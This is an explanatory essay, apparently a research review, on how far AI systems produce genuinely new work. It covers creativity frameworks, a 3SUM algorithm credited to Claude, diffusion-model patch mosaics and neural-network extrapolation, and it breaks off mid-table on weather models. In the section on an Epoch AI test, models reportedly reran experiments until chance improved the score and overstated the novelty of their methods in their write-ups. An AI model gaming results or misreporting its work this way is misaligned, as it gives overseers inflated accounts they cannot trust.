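- *Combinational* creativity arranges existing ideas in new ways.
- *Exploratory* creativity finds new possibilities within a conceptual space, which is roughly a field with its own ideas and tools.
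- *Transformational* creativity makes a new conceptual space. Budd and Scarfe's examples are gravity that isn't a force and harmony without a tonal centre.

Boden didn't consider exploration second-rate. She thought it accounted for many creative achievements, including a good deal of the work that wins Nobel Prizes.

Demis Hassabis, the founder of DeepMind, used a similar scheme in a 2023 talk at MIT, with tiers of interpolation, extrapolation and invention. In the board game Go, extrapolation might be a strong move that no human would have played, and invention might be a new game as good as Go. Interpolation and extrapolation are less precisely defined here than in the ball experiments, since nobody can say where the range of known Go strategies ends.

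The idea of a new conceptual space exposes a weakness in distance measures, which cannot detect novelty along a dimension they don't include. If researchers describe each ball only by its speed and size, a spinning ball of ordinary speed and size gets a novelty score of zero, because neither feature records spin. The computer scientist Kenneth Stanley, whose work Budd and Scarfe draw on heavily, describes transformational creativity as "adding new dimensions to the universe".

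But once somebody adds spin to the list of features, all the old clips have a spin of 0, and a ball with a spin of 0.01 is very close to them. So although the new dimension is a difference in kind, the distance along it can still be tiny. Budd and Scarfe also concede that the boundary between exploring and transforming lies "somewhat, in the eye of the beholder", since one person may see a new field where another sees a new possibility within an old one.

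### The same picture from two networks

Budd and Scarfe therefore put more weight on how a system arrives at its output. Their main example is Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing one they liked from a set of variations. Small neural networks drew the pictures. One line of descent ended in a skull, though nobody had been trying to make one. Changing single parameters in the skull's network opened and closed the mouth or made an eye wink. Researchers then trained the same kind of network to reproduce the skull directly. The new network drew an almost identical picture, but its internal representation was "fractured" and it had no such simple controls.

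Any novelty score based on the pictures would be almost the same for both networks. Budd and Scarfe infer that what matters is whether a system understands and builds on the history of the ideas it uses. In their view, a system without this understanding is merely derivative and will have no way to proceed when it has nothing similar to copy. They also regard the novelty of language models as a kind of accident, since a model that met its training objective perfectly would memorise its data. On this view, language models produce new text only because they fall short of that objective.

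The skull is a good reason not to judge a generator by one output. It is a weaker reason to believe in a difference in kind, because the pictures differed in how they changed when someone adjusted the networks. Researchers could measure the share of adjustments that give a sensible result, and it could be 10% or 60%. An ability that arises by accident, because training fell short of memorisation, is still an ability. What matters is whether the model reliably produces good new work, whatever its training objective.

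### Novel to whom?

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet divides generalisation into degrees. Local generalisation is the ability to handle expected kinds of variation within one task. Broad generalisation extends this to unforeseen situations across related tasks, and extreme generalisation to entirely new tasks across many domains. Chollet measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skills, given its built-in knowledge and its experience. A maze solver that has seen no mazes therefore deserves more credit than one that has practised on a million, even if both solve the same mazes.

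Chollet also distinguishes what is new to the system from what is new to its developers as well. The distinction matters because developers can build their own knowledge of a problem into a system that has never encountered it.

Edward Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) defined novelty relative to an observer instead. The observer watches a system produce a series of things, such as pictures or strategies, and tries to predict later ones. Let L(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting item T after seeing the first t items. The series is

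- novel if, for any fixed t, L(t, T) keeps reaching higher values as T increases
- learnable if, for any fixed T, L(t, T) falls as t increases.

Hughes and colleagues call a system open-ended if its output is both novel and learnable. Static on a television is unpredictable, but it isn't learnable, because watching more of it doesn't help anyone predict the rest. In one of their illustrations, a mouse could never learn to predict a series of aircraft designs and a superintelligent alien would find them unsurprising, but a human engineer would find them both novel and learnable.

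By this definition, novelty is a number, so it comes in degrees, but it can change while the training data stay the same. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as open-ended for human players. Budd and Scarfe point out that other researchers later trained opponents to lead KataGo, an even stronger program, into serious mistakes. These opponents won 97% of their games, and a human expert could learn their method. Such a program is then less novel for a player who has learned the method than for one who hasn't.

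An output can also be novel to a person even if it is an exact copy of something in the training set. Hughes and colleagues' definition therefore cannot replace a measure of distance from the training data, though it may be closer to what people mean when they call an idea original.

### A hypothesis refuted with old tools

*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) refuted two of the main hypotheses in the theory of algorithms. One concerned 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The method taught in algorithms classes takes about n² steps. Decades of work had improved on it only slightly, so computer scientists adopted the hypothesis that no method takes n^(2−ε) steps for any fixed ε above zero. They used this hypothesis to argue that many other problems are also hard. The new algorithm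 takes about n^1.9992 steps. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, discovered it, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it.

The central step multiplies an N × D table of numbers by a D × N table, where D is much smaller than N. The result has N² entries, but the algorithm needs only about N²/√D of them. Computing these one at a time takes about N²√D operations, because each entry requires D multiplications. A method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982 computes the whole result in slightly more than N² operations by repeatedly splitting the work into branches. The new algorithm follows only the branches that lead to entries it needs. Many entries share branches, so the total falls to about N²/D^0.063 operations. Reductions, which turn one problem into another, then use this speedup to produce a faster method for 3SUM.

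This is close to the training data in its ingredients. Coppersmith's method is over forty years old, its central identity is older still, and most of the reductions were already in the literature. But a list of ingredients understates the difficulty, since Alman and Vassilevska Williams had themselves tried similar approaches with other identities, without success. "Combinational" therefore seems too weak, and "exploratory" fits better. In Hassabis's scheme it would presumably be extrapolation.

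The result greatly surprised experts. Fischer (2026), in *Beyond 3SUM-Hardness for Geometric Problems*, called it a "spectacular breakthrough" that undermined a large body of earlier hardness results. Experts also learned from it quickly. Alman and Vassilevska Williams could not extend the improvement to k-SUM, the version with k numbers instead of three, for k ≥ 4. But by 17 November, Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026), in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)*, had found a different 3SUM algorithm and used a similar approach to refute the k-SUM hypothesis for every odd k.

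This case is awkward for the view that everything important is gradual. For a list of a billion numbers, n^1.9992 is less than 2% below n², and Alman and Vassilevska Williams say that the hidden constants are enormous, so the algorithm may have no practical use. Yet any fixed ε above zero, however small, refutes the hypothesis. The threshold at zero matters because the reductions carry any saving of this type from one problem to the next. But it is a threshold in running time, and it does not measure how far the algorithm lies from what Claude had read.

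Some claims about what AI can't do have held up less well. Budd and Scarfe, writing in January 2026, quoted the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's remark that reasoning models had "told us nothing profound we didn't know already". They were more impressed by systems that pair a language model with a separate program to check its proposals. The 3SUM result has since made Buzzard's remark out of date. Huxiu's *Google DeepMind CEO测试AI创造力* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese technology site, argued that AI stays inside the framework of its training data and won't question the basic premises. But in the 3SUM session, an Anthropic employee asked the model to check and improve cryptographic constructions that rely on a related problem being hard. The model instead developed an algorithm that undermined that assumption, producing 16 million tokens (pieces of text) with no human input.

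A defender of the Huxiu view could answer that everyone in the field called this assumption a hypothesis and knew that it might be false. Few physicists in 1900 thought of absolute time as a hypothesis, and an assumption may be much harder to doubt when nobody has identified it as doubtful.

### A training method that models failed to find

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI, a research group, tested whether models could make a discovery comparable to one in a recent paper they had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access, and were told to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing one. The benchmark was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

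On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But it also slowed training, and when compared at similar training times, the part of the method that followed the rules achieved 15%. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Both models had rerun nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and in their write-ups they made their methods sound newer than they were.

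Sol's small gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods, so the 15% does not measure how much it invented. A model could score 15% without inventing anything, and a remarkable invention could score nothing if it failed to train well.

Newer models make the result even harder to interpret. GPT-6 Astra had apparently memorised the SDPO paper and based its method on part of it, but fell short of the published gain. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad results. The idea was not new to these models, so distance from the training data can't explain why they fell short. Owen and Bye conclude that both coming up with ideas and carrying them out are bottlenecks.

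SDPO doesn't look like a greater leap than the 3SUM algorithm. As its name suggests, it combines two familiar methods, self-distillation and policy optimisation. The outcomes more likely differed because a mathematician or a model can check a proof step by step, while a training experiment is slow and its result partly random. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* likewise reports that agents make progress on tasks where success is easy to verify, and warns that such tasks are narrow. The comparison is rough, since different models did the two tasks and nobody knows how many other open problems Anthropic's model failed to solve. But if it holds, a system's success may depend more on how easily it can check its work than on how far that work departs from its training data.

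### General relativity from a library that ends in 1911

Hassabis has proposed a test for the highest kind of invention. Kanchwala (2026) calls it the Einstein Test in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. Developers would train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915.

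General relativity looks like a clear example of transformation, since it replaces Newton's force of gravity with the curvature of space and time. But a score based on predictions of planetary orbits would place it very close to Newton's theory. In 1911, the best-known discrepancy between Newton's theory and observation was that Mercury's orbit turned about 43 arcseconds per century more than the theory predicted. An arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree, and Mercury goes round the sun about 415 times in a century, so the discrepancy is less than a ten-millionth of the angle it travels. A network trained to predict orbits could leave out this discrepancy and be almost as accurate.

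The conceptual change also had stages. By the end of 1911, physicists had special relativity, Hermann Minkowski's four-dimensional space-time and Einstein's principle that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable. Mathematicians had the geometry of curved spaces. In 1913 Einstein and Marcel Grossmann published a theory with curved space-time but the wrong equations. It explained only 18 of Mercury's 43 arcseconds, while the final theory explained all of them. The existence of a theory between Newton's and general relativity is good evidence that novelty is a matter of degree even here. Someone who believes in differences of kind can reply that one of these steps gave up flat space-time, and that no amount of progress within flat space-time would have achieved the same thing. Both descriptions seem right as answers to different questions.

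The choice of year matters a great deal. The Huxiu commentary discusses an earlier version of the test, in which the library ends in 1901 and the target is special relativity. It predicts that a model would notice the conflict between Newton's mechanics and the fixed speed of light and propose many repairs, but would not see that the mistake was to assume that time is absolute. A model with a 1911 library would already have the rejection of absolute time in its training data, along with an example of a physicist giving up a basic premise.

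Failure would be hard to interpret, because there is far less text from before 1911 than a modern model trains on, and the model might simply be too weak. Success could also mislead, because later knowledge might leak in through a modern footnote or a misdated book. The developers also know the answer, so they could unintentionally steer the model towards it. Chollet's distinction between the system and its developers is meant to identify this kind of influence.

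Much of the difficulty comes from treating the test as pass or fail. Developers could train separate models on libraries that end in 1901, 1907, 1911 and 1913, and ask each for a theory of gravity. Each later cutoff would be like narrowing the gap in the ball's training speeds. They could then score each theory by how much of Mercury's drift it explains, and separately by whether it treats space-time as curved.

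## How image generators make new images from familiar patches

A diffusion model that met its training objective perfectly would only reproduce its training images, much as Budd and Scarfe said of language models. Real diffusion models mostly produce new images, so they must fall short of their objective in a useful way. This shortfall is easier to study in diffusion models than in language models because the perfect diffusion model has an exact formula.

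### The ideal score only memorises

The score is the gradient of log p_σ(x), where x is an image with noise of strength σ and p_σ is the probability density of such images. It equals (D(x) − x) / σ², where D(x) is the best possible estimate of the original image.

For a finite training set y₁, …, y_N, D(x) has an exact form. The original must be one of the N training images, so D(x) is their average, weighted by how probable each one is given x:

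D(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ(x) yᵢ

wᵢ(x) = exp(−‖x − yᵢ‖² / 2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖x − yⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

The ideal score is therefore

score(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ(x) (yᵢ − x) / σ²

Each training image pulls x towards itself with a strength set by its weight wᵢ. When there is a lot of noise, many images have similar weights and D(x) is a blur of them all. As σ falls, small differences in distance affect the weights more. The nearest training image gains weight and pulls x closer, which increases its weight again. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, describe this as positive feedback. By the end, one training image has all the weight and x has become a copy of it.

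Their simplest example has just two training images, one all black and one all white. Suppose each is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, with black as −1 and white as +1. The formula then gives the same estimate for every pixel:

D(x) = tanh(S / σ²)

S is the sum of all 1,024 pixel values in x, and tanh is a function that rises smoothly from −1 to 1. If the average pixel value is 0.02, barely lighter than mid-grey, S is about 20. The white image then has 93% of the weight at σ = 4 and would have more than 99.99% at σ = 2, so the whole picture turns white.

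### Matching windows instead of whole images

Kamb and Ganguli asked what a network does if its design prevents it from computing the ideal score. They studied convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in a picture. A purely convolutional network has two restrictions. It is *local*, meaning that its estimate for a pixel depends only on a window of nearby pixels, and *equivariant*, meaning that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount.

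They then derived the best score that a network could compute under each restriction:

- With equivariance alone, the network compares x with every training image in every possible position. It still produces whole training images, though it may shift them.
- With locality alone, each pixel compares its own window with the same window in every training image. Pixels that are far apart can follow different training images, but each patch stays where it was in its original picture.
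- With both, each pixel compares its window with every training patch of that size, from any position in any training image.

The formula for the third case looks much like the ideal one. The estimate for pixel p is

D_p(x) = Σₖ wₖ cₖ

where k runs over all the training patches, cₖ is the pixel at the centre of patch k, and wₖ has the same form as before but measures distances between patches. The positive feedback now happens separately in each window. A pixel in one corner has no information about which training image the opposite corner is following, so the two can go different ways.

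Kamb and Ganguli proved that if the generation process converges, every pixel in the finished image equals the centre pixel of the training patch that most resembles the area around it. They call such an image a *patch mosaic*.

Most real networks break the second restriction slightly. They fill the area beyond the picture's edge with zeros, so any zeros from there in a pixel's window give some information about the pixel's position. Kamb and Ganguli allow for this by matching windows at an edge only to patches from the same distance to that edge.

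### Millions of pictures from two

With the black and white training images and a window of 3 × 3 pixels, the estimate for pixel p is tanh(S_p / σ²), where S_p is the sum of the nine pixel values in p's window. Each estimate depends only on its own window, so one part of the picture can turn white while another turns black. Once the noise has gone, a pixel keeps its colour only if most of its window has that colour.

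This rule excludes most pictures. A lone white pixel on a black background turns black because the other eight pixels in its window are black. The corner of a white rectangle also turns black, because only four of the nine pixels in its window are white. But a 4 × 4 white square with its four corner pixels missing satisfies the rule, and so do stripes at least two pixels wide. If the edges of the picture wrap round, as in Kamb and Ganguli's example, more than 4.8 million pictures made only of vertical stripes satisfy the rule without being one of the two training pictures.

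### Predicting real networks, picture by picture

Kamb and Ganguli tested the theory by training two kinds of convolutional network on small pictures of digits, clothes, everyday things (CIFAR-10) and celebrity faces. The ResNet is a stack of convolutional layers, and its window can be at most 17 × 17 pixels. The U-Net shrinks the picture in stages and then enlarges it, so its window can cover the whole picture.

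In both networks, the window that mattered started wide and shrank to about 3 × 3 pixels by the end of generation. The theory doesn't predict these sizes, so Kamb and Ganguli chose the size at each noise level whose estimates best matched the trained network's. They fitted nothing else. They then gave the theory and the network the same starting noise and compared the finished pictures. The table shows the median r² over 100 pictures, where 1 is a perfect match. It also shows the same comparison for the ideal model that only memorises.

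| Network | Training pictures | Patch theory | Memorising model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | Digits | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| ResNet | Clothes | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| ResNet | Faces | 0.96 | 0.47 |
| U-Net | Digits | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| U-Net | Clothes | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| U-Net | CIFAR-10 | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| U-Net | Faces | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| U-Net with attention | CIFAR-10 | 0.77 | 0.48 |

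These figures are impressive for a theory that involves no training, only a search through the training patches. The results for clothes are weaker evidence, because shirts look so alike that even the memorising model scores up to 0.80. On CIFAR-10, where the pictures vary most, the gap between the two columns is very large.

The U-Net trained on faces best fits a different version of the theory than the other purely convolutional networks do. The version with locality alone, in which patches keep their places, scored 0.90, while the version that lets patches move scored 0.85. Eyes and mouths appear in nearly the same place in every picture in this dataset, and a U-Net can use the picture's distant edges to work out where a pixel is. The ResNet can't do this near the middle of the picture, and its faces were less well formed.

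The theory also reproduces the networks' mistakes. Networks trained on clothes sometimes drew trousers with three legs or tops with three sleeves, and the theory produced the same errors from the same starting noise. In the last part of the process, the windows are less than about five pixels wide, so two parts of the picture can each develop into a trouser leg without information about how many legs there already are. This is probably also why larger image generators became notorious for extra fingers, though Kamb and Ganguli tested only small networks.

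The match is weakest for the U-Net with *attention*, a mechanism that lets each part of a picture draw on any other part. Kamb and Ganguli took this network from another developer and used window sizes they had fitted to the ResNet. Some of its pictures were as incoherent as the theory's and looked very similar to them, while others were coherent but looked little like the prediction. In the largest group, the network's picture looked like a tidied version of the mosaic, with a recognisable object against a smoother background. Attention therefore seems to add the coherence between distant patches that the theory lacks.

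### Does locality come from the network or the data?

A U-Net relies mostly on nearby pixels in the later stages of generation, even though its design lets it use the whole picture. This suggests that Kamb and Ganguli's explanation of locality is incomplete.

Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, trace this locality to the images instead. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, so each helps to predict the other. Suppose two neighbouring pixels each have a variance of 1, their correlation is 0.9, and noise is added to both. The best linear estimate of one pixel's original value is a weighted sum of the two noisy values. With a noise variance of 1, the weights are 0.37 for the pixel itself and 0.28 for its neighbour. With a noise variance of 0.01, they are 0.95 and 0.04. The estimate relies less on the neighbour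 as the noise falls, so the window of useful pixels narrows purely because of how the pixels are correlated.

The general form of this estimate is the Wiener filter. It splits pictures into patterns of pixels that vary together, and multiplies each pattern by

λ² / (λ² + σ²)

where λ² is the pattern's variance across the training set. Patterns much stronger than the noise pass through almost unchanged, and much weaker ones nearly vanish.

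Lukoianov and colleagues measured how strongly an output pixel responds to each input pixel in trained networks. On CIFAR-10, the responses of both a U-Net and a transformer, whose attention layers can draw on the whole picture, resembled those of the Wiener filter. On centred faces, the responses extended beyond nearby pixels and followed correlations between distant features such as the two eyes. In the most direct test, they added a faint letter W, in a random colour, to every CIFAR-10 picture and trained a new U-Net. At low noise, the pixels that influenced its central output pixel formed a W.

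They also built their own patch model, which compares only the pixels that the Wiener filter relies on. Its outputs had an average r² of 0.589 with those of a U-Net trained on CIFAR-10. Kamb and Ganguli's model scored 0.303, below the Wiener filter alone, at 0.408.

That 0.303 is far below the 0.90 that Kamb and Ganguli reported for their U-Net, but the two groups used different networks and probably different measures. Lukoianov and colleagues' r² can be negative (the memorising model scored −0.549), whereas Kamb and Ganguli's appears to be a squared correlation, which can't be negative and ignores errors in overall brightness and contrast. A second U-Net of the same design, trained from different random starting values, scored 0.852. This comparison is more worrying, because it means even the better patch model missed much of what the two networks had in common.

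The W experiment is strong evidence that data shape the window, at least in a network that can see the whole picture, but the network's design also matters. In *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, Levine and Weiss (2026) trained several versions of a U-Net on the same 1,000 celebrity faces and started them all from the same noise. The usual version, which shrinks the picture three times, produced new, fairly realistic faces. A version with four shrinking stages, which widen the window, mostly copied training pictures, while a version with two produced badly distorted faces. Reducing the number of channels, which hold the network's internal description of the picture, made the faces blurry even though the window stayed the same size. Since the training data never changed, data statistics alone can't explain these differences, and window size can't explain the blurring.

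Levine and Weiss also trained simpler networks that compress the whole picture into a short list of numbers and then restore it. With a list of 1,000 numbers, one for each training face, the network copied its training images. With 500 or 100, it produced new images, though they lost detail. Other restrictions besides locality can therefore prevent copying, but locality may be an unusually good one for photographs, because the parts of a photograph can often change independently.

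### Two networks, two sets of faces

If new pictures are mosaics of training patches, we might expect networks trained on different photographs to make different pictures. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) tested this with pairs of U-Nets in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*. They trained the two networks in each pair on separate sets of celebrity photographs, with duplicates removed, and then had both generate pictures from the same noise.

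With up to 100 photographs per set, each network produced near copies of photographs in its own set. With 1,000, the pictures resembled training photographs but were distorted in places. With 100,000, the two networks produced almost the same face, which didn't look like any photograph in either set.

This is better evidence of generalisation than a good score on test photographs, because it shows that the output hardly depended on which photographs the network had seen. The patch theory may explain why. Two sets of 100,000 faces with no photograph in common probably still contain nearly the same patches of eyebrow or cheek, so the same noise would lead to nearly the same mosaic of patches.

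The result may also help explain Levine and Weiss's findings. They trained on 1,000 faces, the number at which Kadkhodaie and colleagues' networks were between copying and generalising. Small design changes may matter more with 1,000 faces than with 100,000.

Kadkhodaie and colleagues give a different account of what the networks learn. A denoiser keeps some patterns in a noisy picture and suppresses others. In their networks, the patterns were waves that followed the outlines in the picture and filled the smooth areas between them. These waves adapt to each picture, whereas the Wiener filter uses the same patterns for every picture. The networks still partly relied on such waves after training on artificial images that other patterns would have suited better, which suggests that the tendency comes from the network and not the data.

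That preference may be specific to convolutional networks. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) found further evidence for it in U-Nets, but transformers did not appear to share it. Transformers also generate new images, so waves of this kind can't be necessary for novelty.

### Training stops before copying starts

Many networks are large enough to memorise their training images but don't. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, found that networks take much longer to learn to copy than to make good new pictures. They trained U-Nets on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale images of faces and checked their output throughout training. They identified copies by the one-third rule that Hagemann and colleagues used to set their threshold for crystals.

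A network with 4 million parameters produced good pictures after about 100,000 training steps, however many faces the training set contained. It began copying training faces after roughly 300 steps per face in the set, which is about 300,000 steps for a thousand faces and almost ten million for 32,768. By the same rule, a network trained on fewer than about 330 faces would begin copying before its pictures were good. Wider networks reached both points sooner. With enough training images, a network of a given size can't represent the ideal score, so it never memorises them.

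Copying starts later with more faces, even when the network is trained on each face just as often. Bonnaire and colleagues kept that frequency the same for every set size by using the entire training set at every step, and the delay still grew in proportion to the number of faces.

They attribute it to the shape of the ideal score. Suppose the training set is two single-pixel pictures, one black and one white. At σ = 0.1, the ideal estimate jumps from −0.96 to 0.96 as the noisy value rises from −0.02 to 0.02. A large training set produces a great many such jumps, and neural networks learn smooth functions much sooner than jagged ones. For most of training, the network therefore has a smoothed version of the ideal score, close to what it would have learned from unlimited data.

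This explains why networks don't copy, but not what they make instead. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, argue that the question of why networks don't copy is largely settled for large models, and that researchers should now study what a network learns before it starts to memorise. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, the Fréchet distance, a common measure, failed to show when the model went from making new pictures to copying. The distance from generated pictures to the training set stayed almost the same as the distance to unseen pictures. Image quality also got worse for a while in the middle of training and then recovered, which they had not expected from existing theory.

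The same model can also produce new images and copy old ones. Bonnaire and colleagues cite earlier work showing that Stable Diffusion and DALL·E, two large image generators, reproduced some of their training images. *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (2025) examined several models, including Stable Diffusion 1.4, and found that they represent memorised images differently from new ones internally. Memorised images were also much harder to alter by adjusting that representation.

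### Softer windows and transformers

Later work has replaced the square window with weights on individual pixels. In *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections*, Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood (2026) showed that several patch theories, including those of Kamb and Ganguli and of Lukoianov and colleagues, are special cases of one formula. In all of them, a pixel either counts fully towards the match between two patches or doesn't count at all. Niedoba and colleagues let each pixel count to any degree and fitted these weights to a trained network. This brought the estimates closer to the network's for all three theories they tested on CIFAR-10. Adding mirror images of the training pictures to the library of patches also helped.

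Even these softer windows are the same for every picture, whereas attention can select different patches for different pictures. In *How Do DiTs Denoise?*, Kang, Chen and Cheng (2026) tested whether transformers do this. They hid most of a noisy picture from trained transformers and measured how well each one could clean up a target patch using what was still visible. They then revealed more of the picture, one patch at a time, in an order set by one of several rules. One rule revealed the patches nearest to the target first. Another ordered patches by how much attention a network gave each one in that picture.

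With little noise, the attention rule beat every fixed rule. The patches it chose followed visible shapes in the picture and didn't have to be next to each other. With a lot of noise, choosing patches simply by distance worked as well or better, presumably because there were hardly any shapes to follow. Patches chosen by a network with 131 million parameters were also useful to a separately trained network with 459 million, which suggests that the pictures largely determine which patches are informative.

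The networks' errors generally fell quickly as the first few patches appeared, and the networks needed more of the picture when it was noisier. Transformers therefore seem to work from limited parts of a picture too, though not from a fixed window. But Kang, Chen and Cheng measured how well the networks removed noise and didn't test whether the pictures a transformer generates are mosaics of training patches, as Kamb and Ganguli did for convolutional networks.

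*A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) extends the patch theory to models whose data consist of separate symbols instead of continuous brightness values. It, too, covers only local, equivariant networks and leaves attention for later work.

### Novelty at different scales

How new a patch mosaic is depends on the size of the pieces being compared. A picture made from the all-black and all-white training images might be half black and half white, in stripes at least two pixels wide. It differs from each training image in half its pixels, which is as far as any black-and-white picture can be from the nearer of the two. Yet every 3 × 3 patch in it matches a training patch in at least six of its nine pixels. Its novelty score would be as high as possible if whole pictures were compared, but low if small patches were.

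The training patches also limit how new an image can be. A model that followed the theory exactly would take every finished pixel from the centre of some training patch, so it could recombine patches but never make a grey pixel from training images with only black and white pixels. Real networks follow the theory only approximately, so they may sometimes go a little beyond recombination.

The video models that combined familiar objects in new scenes did something similar on a larger scale. But all the image studies above used still pictures, and building a video from familiar patches would be harder. If the patches extend over several frames, they include motion, and no training patch shows a ball moving at 5 units.

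## What networks do beyond their training data, and what extends their reach

A network gives some output for every input, even for a ball at 5 units that matches no training patch. Theorists can partly predict that output for simple networks, and experimenters have found regular patterns in the outputs of larger ones.

### Continuing in a straight line

Many networks consist largely of ReLUs (rectified linear units). A unit with a single input x outputs max(0, wx + b), where training sets the weight w and the bias b. Its graph is flat on one side of the point x = −b/w and a sloping line on the other. When a network combines many of these units, its graph becomes a chain of straight segments, which can follow a curve closely if the segments are short. But the chain has a limited number of bends, and beyond the last one it continues as a straight line.

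Keyulu Xu and colleagues proved in 2021 that trained ReLU networks approach this straight line quickly in any direction from the origin. Suppose a network learns the rule y = x² from examples with x between −1 and 1. At x = 1, the curve has a height of 1 and a slope of 2. If the network continues along the tangent, it predicts

1 + 2(x − 1) = 2x − 1

At x = 3 this gives 5 instead of 9, and at x = 10 it gives 19 instead of 100. The error is exactly (x − 1)², so it is tiny just outside the training range and grows smoothly from there. A real network's slope may differ somewhat from 2, but no straight line can stay close to this curve for long.

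If the true rule is itself linear, the network can be right at any distance from its training data. Xu and colleagues proved this, provided the training examples point in enough different directions. The law of inertia is linear, since a ball's later speed equals its earlier speed. The video models still got fast balls wrong, probably because they received compressed pictures instead of speeds, and pictures of a moving ball don't change linearly with its speed.

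If designers give the network x² as an extra input, the task becomes linear and the network can be right at 3 and at 10. Xu and colleagues used the same reasoning to explain why some networks can find shortest routes on maps larger than any in training. The task is to add up distances and pick the smallest total. If designers build the "pick the smallest" step into the network, it only has to learn the addition, but they have to know that this step is needed.

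### Falling back on a constant

A different pattern is common when the input is a photograph or a text. Katie Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as inputs become less familiar, a network's predictions often drift towards one constant value. The constant is usually close to the best answer that the network could give without looking at the input:

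c* = the value of c that minimises (1/N) Σᵢ L(c, yᵢ)

Here y₁ to y_N are the right answers in the training data and L is the penalty for an error. If the penalty is the squared error, c* is the average answer. For a network that estimates speeds spread evenly from 1 to 4, c* would be 2.5. For a classifier with ten equally common classes, c* is a probability of 10% for each class.

To measure how far the inputs had shifted, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell training examples from test examples. The score is the average probability the classifier gives to the right answer on the test examples. A score of 0.5 means the classifier can't tell the two sets apart, and 1 means it always can. The score stops rising once the sets are fully separate, so balls at 5 units and at 40 would both score 1. The researchers also point out that the score can mislead, because a test set made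 up of a single familiar kind of example is easy for the classifier to recognise but not hard for the model.

They used eight datasets and three kinds of penalty. The shifts included corrupted photographs, sketches of objects that the network knew from photographs, skin images from other countries and product reviews by other customers. Predictions moved closer to the constant as the shift score rose. The evidence from the reviews is weaker because the researchers kept only the shifted reviews that the model had misclassified, and a model is often less confident about misclassified reviews even without a shift.

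Each layer of a network multiplies the signal from the layer before it by a set of weights and adds biases. The researchers' explanation is that, after training, the weights respond mainly to a few patterns common in the training data. The signal from an unfamiliar input fits these patterns poorly, so it shrinks, then shrinks further in later layers. If 60% of the signal survived each layer, only 13% would remain after four. The biases don't depend on the input, so they come to dominate the output. When the researchers set the signal in a late layer to zero, the biases alone gave an output close to c*.

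The pattern has exceptions. When the researchers altered pictures of digits to fool a classifier, the signal grew and the predictions moved away from the constant. A network that estimated people's ages reverted to the constant when the pictures were blurry, but not when they had random specks. It guessed higher ages for the speckled faces, perhaps because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

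When a network does revert, developers can choose what it reverts to. Katie Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward for naming each of ten classes, with 1 point for a right answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. Naming any particular class scores −3.5 points on average, so a network that falls back on the averages declines to answer. The network declined more often as the pictures became noisier, while an ordinary classifier, which had no option to decline, kept guessing.

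### How both patterns can hold

A network can continue in a straight line for some unfamiliar inputs and fall back on a constant for others. Suppose it has two inputs, and in training x₁ varies around zero while x₂ is always zero. It might learn the rule

f = 0.5 + 2x₁

and give x₂ no weight. The input (1, 0) gives 2.5 and the input (3, 0) gives 6.5, which continues the line. The input (0, 1) is no larger than (1, 0), but it points in a direction that the weights ignore, so the output is 0.5, the average answer in training.

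The theorems are consistent with this. Xu and colleagues' result applies to inputs that keep growing in one direction, while the theorem about shrinking signals applies to inputs of limited size. A rotated digit has roughly the same amount of ink as an upright one, but in different places, so it resembles (0, 1) more than (3, 0).

Katie Kang and colleagues tested networks that predict labels or numbers, not generators. The storms that weakened in forecasts and the accident videos that ended calmly look like the same tendency, but those outputs kept much of the input, and the storms even followed roughly the right paths. My guess is that a generator may fall back on a default only for the part of the input it can't use, but matching familiar patches could produce similar outputs.

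### Small errors in long rollouts

Developers often train a model on true histories and then run it on its own output, so its rollouts can drift towards unfamiliar inputs. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) points out that more training of this kind doesn't solve the problem, because the model's own slightly wrong frames never appear in the training data.

If each step multiplied an existing error by 1.01, a two-year weather rollout in six-hour steps (2,920 steps) would multiply it by about four trillion. In practice, something else goes wrong long before the error gets that large. Some growth is also correct, because the real atmosphere amplifies small disturbances. A forecast for next year can therefore differ completely from the real weather and still be realistic, so researchers check whether it looks like possible weather.

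Lehmann, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) ran eight models for two years each in *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models*. The table shows four of them, and the ranges cover different variables, such as temperature and wind.

| Model | What happened | When |
|---|---|---|
| FourCastNet | Values grew without limit | After 10 to 12 days |
| GraphCast | Values grew without limit | After 315 to 453 days |
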